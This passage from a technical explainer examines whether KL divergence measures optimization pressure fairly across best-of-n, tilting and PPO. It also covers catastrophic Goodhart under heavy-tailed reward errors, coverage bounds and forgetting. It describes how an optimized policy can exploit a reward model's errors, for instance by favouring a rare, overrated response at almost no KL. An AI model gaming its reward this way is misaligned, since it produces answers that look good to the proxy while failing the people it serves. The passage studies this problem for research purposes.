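| 4 billion | Noise-free | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |

In the noisy settings, about a third of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. The law still fitted fairly well, even though gold rewards were skewed rather than Gaussian in the four prompts the researchers examined.

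The close fits do not show that a nat of KL represents the same optimization pressure for both methods, because the fitted lines relate peak reward to the amount of data and do not include KL. The fits test the log M part of the law, and even there the exact form is uncertain, since log M fitted the peaks of the smallest proxy about as well as √(log M). Each method also had its own slope and intercept, so the two could follow the same form but reach different peak rewards with the same amount of data.

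The evidence is also limited to best-of-n and tilting, which both reweight samples from the reference policy by reward without changing the model's weights. Theory already predicts that the two methods achieve almost the same reward at a given KL when rewards are roughly Gaussian. The dispute is mainly about trained policies, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

### KL spent on changes unrelated to reward

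Gao and colleagues argued that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the reward. A Gaussian example shows how much this can cost. Suppose that responses vary along many independent features, each following a standard bell curve under the reference policy, and that the reward depends on only one of them. A method moves the centre of the distribution by a distance s, at an angle θ to the feature that matters. Then

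KL = s²/2 and gain = σ·s·cos θ.

Solving for the KL at a given gain gives

KL = gain² / (2σ²·cos²θ).

A policy that moves straight toward higher reward needs 0.5 nats of KL to raise reward by one standard deviation. If it moves at an angle θ of 60 degrees to that direction, cos²θ is 1/4, so the same gain takes four times as much KL, or 2 nats. At 90 degrees, no amount of KL raises the reward. With many features, a random change is nearly always close to 90 degrees. With 100 features, cos²θ averages 1/100 over random directions, so noise in training mostly adds KL without raising the reward.

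The chain rule for KL, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use in one of their proofs, separates the two kinds of change. For a given prompt, the total KL equals

KL between the two reward distributions + average KL between responses that have the same reward.

Only the first part reflects selection for reward. In the example with an angle of 60 degrees and 2 nats, it is 0.5 nats, and the other 1.5 nats come from features that don't affect the reward. The second part is zero for the tilted policy and for best-of-n with random tie-breaking, because both treat responses with equal rewards alike, but it can be large for a trained policy. If a policy is 150 nats from the reference and its proxy rewards follow the same bell curve as the reference's, shifted up by four standard deviations, selection for reward accounts for 8 nats and other changes for 142.

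Equal KL does not mean equal optimization pressure in a comparison between best-of-n and PPO, most clearly because the share of the KL unrelated to reward can differ between the two methods. This matters less when both methods train weights in similar ways, as in the online–offline comparison, but the share can still differ there. An experimenter could estimate the reward-related part of the KL by drawing many responses per prompt from both policies and comparing the distributions of their scores.

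### Large rewards at almost no KL

The opposite failure occurs when a small KL hides a large change in reward. Suppose that the reference policy writes a certain response once in a million tries, and that the optimized policy writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The KL is

0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999999) = 0.08 nats.

With Gaussian rewards, a policy could gain at most 0.41 standard deviations at this KL. But if the proxy mistakenly gives the rare response a reward of 1,000, while typical rewards vary by about one point, the average proxy reward rises by 10 points, even though the other 99% of responses are no better than before. KL depends on how often the policy produces the rare response, not on how extreme its reward is.

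Kwa and colleagues prove that this can happen at any KL, however small, if rewards are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of x. Their proof chooses a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward then rises by about c or more. As t grows, the new policy produces rewards above t less often. Such rewards also become rarer under the reference policy, but with heavy tails this happens too slowly to keep the KL up, so the KL goes to zero.

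The table shows this for c = 10 with a heavy tail and a light tail. For the heavy tail, the reference policy's probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and the average reward rises by about 15 points in every row. For the light tail, the probability is exp(−t), and the average reward rises by 10 points.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
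|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.00 |

If the gold reward has a light tail, it can hardly change when the KL is near zero. The proxy reward can then grow without limit while the gold reward stays at the reference policy's level, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If instead the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit.

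Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores were approximately normally distributed, which suggests a light tail. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the chat model would almost never have written it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

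That search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and both models were small by 2024 standards. A light-tailed reward also does not guarantee light-tailed errors, though it makes them likely. The threat is probably greater for rewards that come from the real world, such as trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed. It cannot arise with pass/fail rewards, because no response can score above 1.

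Overoptimization does not require heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues think that gold rewards fell in the 2022 experiments because the errors depended on response quality. For example, if a proxy makes large errors only on responses whose gold reward is within one standard deviation of average, nearly all of the very highest proxy scores belong to those responses, so extreme selection cannot raise the gold reward by more than one standard deviation.

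### What an average over prompts hides

Experimenters plot KL as an average over prompts, so two methods with the same average can have different KLs on individual prompts. The analytic formula gives best-of-n the same KL on every prompt. A policy trained with a single β should ideally have a higher KL on prompts where the reward varies more.

Suppose two prompts have Gaussian rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the average KL is 2 nats. The table uses the best possible policy for each way of dividing the KL between the prompts.

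| Division of KL | KL on each prompt (nats) | Gain on each prompt | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 and 2.0 | 2.00 and 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Best | 0.4 and 3.6 | 0.89 and 8.05 | 4.47 |

The best division of KL across prompts could reach the average gain of 4.00 with 1.6 nats. In this example, a method can be 12% ahead at equal KL because it divides the KL better across prompts, even if neither method is better on any single prompt at a given KL.

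Best-of-n can recover most of this difference by varying n between prompts. Drawing 19 responses to each prompt gives a KL of about 2 nats on both and an average gain of 3.7. Drawing 3 for the first prompt and 97 for the second keeps the average KL at about 2 nats but raises the average gain to 4.2. It also raises the total number of samples from 38 to 100.

Average KL can also hide a collapse on a few prompts. A policy that leaves 99 prompts out of 100 unchanged and moves 200 nats on the last one has an average KL of 2 nats. If all prompts have the same reward spread σ, its average gain is at most 0.2σ, while a policy that moves 2 nats on every prompt can gain up to 2σ. Both policies have the same horizontal position on a plot of average KL, so reporting the spread of KL across prompts would help distinguish them.

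Response length also affects the KL of trained policies and best-of-n differently. A trained policy that drifts by 0.02 nats per token has a KL of 2 nats over 100 tokens and 8 nats over 400 tokens. The KL of best-of-16 is at most 1.84 nats whether responses have 20 tokens or 2,000. A comparison on long responses can therefore put the trained policy much further right on the KL axis than one on short responses, although the strength of selection has not changed. Dividing KL by length does not solve this, because best-of-n would then seem to optimize less as responses grow longer.

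### Selection, exploitation and forgetting

Researchers use KL to gauge three things that need not change together: how strongly a method has selected for reward, how far it has exploited the proxy's errors, and how much of its other abilities the model has lost. KL limits the first, as shown above. How it relates to the other two depends on facts that KL does not measure.

Exploitation depends on the quality of the proxy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* includes an experiment that varies only the proxy. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and best-of-n selected among up to 256 answers with either a strong or a weak reward model. A language model judge then scored the selected answers for harmlessness. Scores improved considerably with more samples under the strong reward model, but stayed near 0.5 and fell at large n under the weak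 one. Best-of-256 has a KL of at most 4.55 nats in both cases, so an experimenter could not have used KL to identify which policy was being harmed by its proxy.

KL does limit exploitation if the proxy's errors have a known maximum. If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε, the gains in proxy reward and gold reward differ by at most 2ε times the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses, and it is at most √(KL/2) for every method. Mroueh gives a tighter bound for best-of-n, which is 0.47 for n = 4. With errors of up to half a point, the two gains from best-of-4 can therefore differ by at most 0.47 points. However, nobody knows a reward model's largest error over all possible strings.

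The evidence that KL is a useful measure across training methods is better for forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues reported a close link between KL and forgetting, which Lambert finds surprising because they measured KL on the new task's data, not on the old tasks where the model lost ability.

Two further tests by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm matters only through the distribution it produces. In the first, they constructed supervised training data that solved the new task with the smallest possible KL, and training on it gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the second, supervised training on outputs from a reinforcement-learned model matched that model's trade-off.

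*Retaining by Doing* found a weaker correlation between KL and forgetting, 0.52, which means that KL explained about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Part of the weakness could be measurement error, since the paper estimated each KL from only 100 examples. But the paper also covered more realistic tasks, where a policy can change in more ways.

Even if KL perfectly predicted forgetting in trained models, it would not do so for best-of-n, which changes no weights. Both papers used KL from the reference policy to the optimized one, which is 12.2 nats for best-of-16 by formula. A trained model with that much drift might well have forgotten something, but with best-of-n the original model is intact once the system stops selecting. Selection can still do harm if the reward model prefers bad answers on some prompts, but that is exploitation, not forgetting. Comparing PPO with best-of-n at equal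 KL is therefore a poor way to tell which one preserves more of the model's abilities. Testing both on unrelated tasks would measure that directly.

### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

Theorists who study imperfect proxies often replace KL with coverage. For a policy π, this is the average probability ratio

C = E_π[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ].

C is the average, over the policy's responses, of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence is C − 1, and C is 1 for the reference policy. For best-of-n, C is at most n²/(2n−1), which is about n/2 when n is large. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it is much less sensitive to responses that have become far more likely.

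| Policy | KL (nats) | Coverage C |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 2.3 |
| Tilted policy at the same KL, Gaussian rewards | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| 1% on a response that the reference writes once in a million tries | 0.08 | 101 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 500 |
| Tilted policy at the same KL, Gaussian rewards | 5.91 | 136,000 |

The policy with the rare response has moved less than best-of-4 when measured by KL, but far more when measured by coverage. The table also shows that best-of-n and the tilted policy have very different coverage, even though they are nearly equal on a reward–KL plot. Best-of-n can't multiply any response's probability by more than n, while tilting has no such limit when rewards are Gaussian.

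Coverage matters for exploitation because of a simple inequality. Let ε² be the proxy's average squared error on responses from the reference policy. The average amount by which the proxy overrates the optimized policy's responses is then at most

√( C·ε² ).

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.15 for best-of-4 and 1.0 for the policy with the rare response. The second value is reached if the proxy overrates only that response, by 100 points. The average squared error under the reference policy is then 100²/1,000,000 = 0.01, as assumed. The optimized policy produces that response 1% of the time, so the proxy overrates the policy by one point on average. The proxy would still look accurate when evaluated on the reference policy's responses.

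Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that the same quantity limits what any method can achieve. Regret is the amount by which a method's gold reward falls short of that of a comparison policy. They prove that for every method and every attainable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the comparison policy has coverage of at most C and the regret is at least

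¼·√( C·ε² ).

With C = 400 and ε = 0.1, the method falls at least half a point short. No amount of computation helps, because the proxy lacks the necessary information.

They also find that best-of-n can be optimal if the probability ratio has a small maximum and n is well chosen. Under weaker assumptions about coverage, it falls short of the best guarantee, and its performance gets worse beyond some n. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, accepts or rejects the same samples to approximate a policy with a chi-squared penalty. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy did not fall.

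*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* reaches a more favourable result for best-of-n by making a stronger assumption. It converts rewards to ranks between 0 and 1 and bounds the regret by

s·(√C₁ + √C₂) + √( 2·log(1 + (C₁ − 1)/n) ),

where s is the proxy's largest error, and C₁ and C₂ are one divided by the reference probabilities of the best responses by the proxy and by the gold reward. More samples only improve this bound. The two results are compatible. If even the largest error is small, more samples can do little harm. If only the average error is small, more samples make it likelier that best-of-n finds a rare, badly overrated response.

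The bound is too loose to predict results. If both best responses have a probability of 1% and the largest error is 0.01, it limits regret to 0.34 at n = 10,000. At n = 100 it exceeds 1, so it is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound is useful for showing which properties matter, and KL is not one of them.

The same theory applies to training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to preference optimization and proves a regret bound in which coverage plays the same role. The resulting method, χ-PO, has a much better guarantee than DPO but only slightly outperformed it in the test by Nguyen and colleagues.

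Coverage is a poor replacement for KL on the horizontal axis. In the Gaussian example, C is exp(s²) at any angle, so coverage also counts changes unrelated to reward. It is also very hard to measure. Log C is never smaller than the KL, so a policy at 30 nats has a coverage of at least 10 trillion. A few responses with very large ratios can dominate such an average, and an ordinary sample will probably miss them. For best-of-n alone, the choice makes little difference because, when n is large, the KL is about log n − 1 and log C is about log n − 0.69, so the two axes differ by a nearly constant amount.

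### Proxy reward and computation

Proxy reward, the alternative axis that Gao and colleagues tried, measures selection more directly than KL. Win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the proxy, does the same without depending on the reward model's units, and an experimenter can convert it into an equivalent n. Best-of-n wins a share n/(n+1) of comparisons, so a policy with a proxy win rate W has selected about as strongly as best-of-n with

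n = W/(1 − W).

A PPO policy with a proxy win rate of 98% would correspond to best-of-49, which has a KL of at most 2.9 nats, even if the PPO policy's own KL is 40. This win-rate scale stops being useful when a policy beats nearly everything the reference policy writes. Telling 99.9% from 99.99% takes many thousands of comparisons, and beyond that range the scale cannot distinguish between extreme proxy scores, which are the most suspicious.

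Developers may care most about how much computation a method uses. Huang and colleagues measure this by counting the responses that a method samples and scores. This works well for methods that select at inference time, but a comparison with training depends on how many queries the model will answer. Suppose PPO samples 1.5 million responses during training. Best-of-16 draws 15 extra responses per query, so it reaches the same total after 100,000 queries. If we ignore the computation for PPO's updates, best-of-16 uses less computation than PPO only when the model answers fewer queries than that.

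Computation is a poor measure of optimization pressure because a method can waste it. A training run with a learning rate near zero uses as much computation as a normal run but applies almost no selection. Conversely, a model that perfectly imitates best-of-16 has the same KL and strength of selection but needs only one sample per query.
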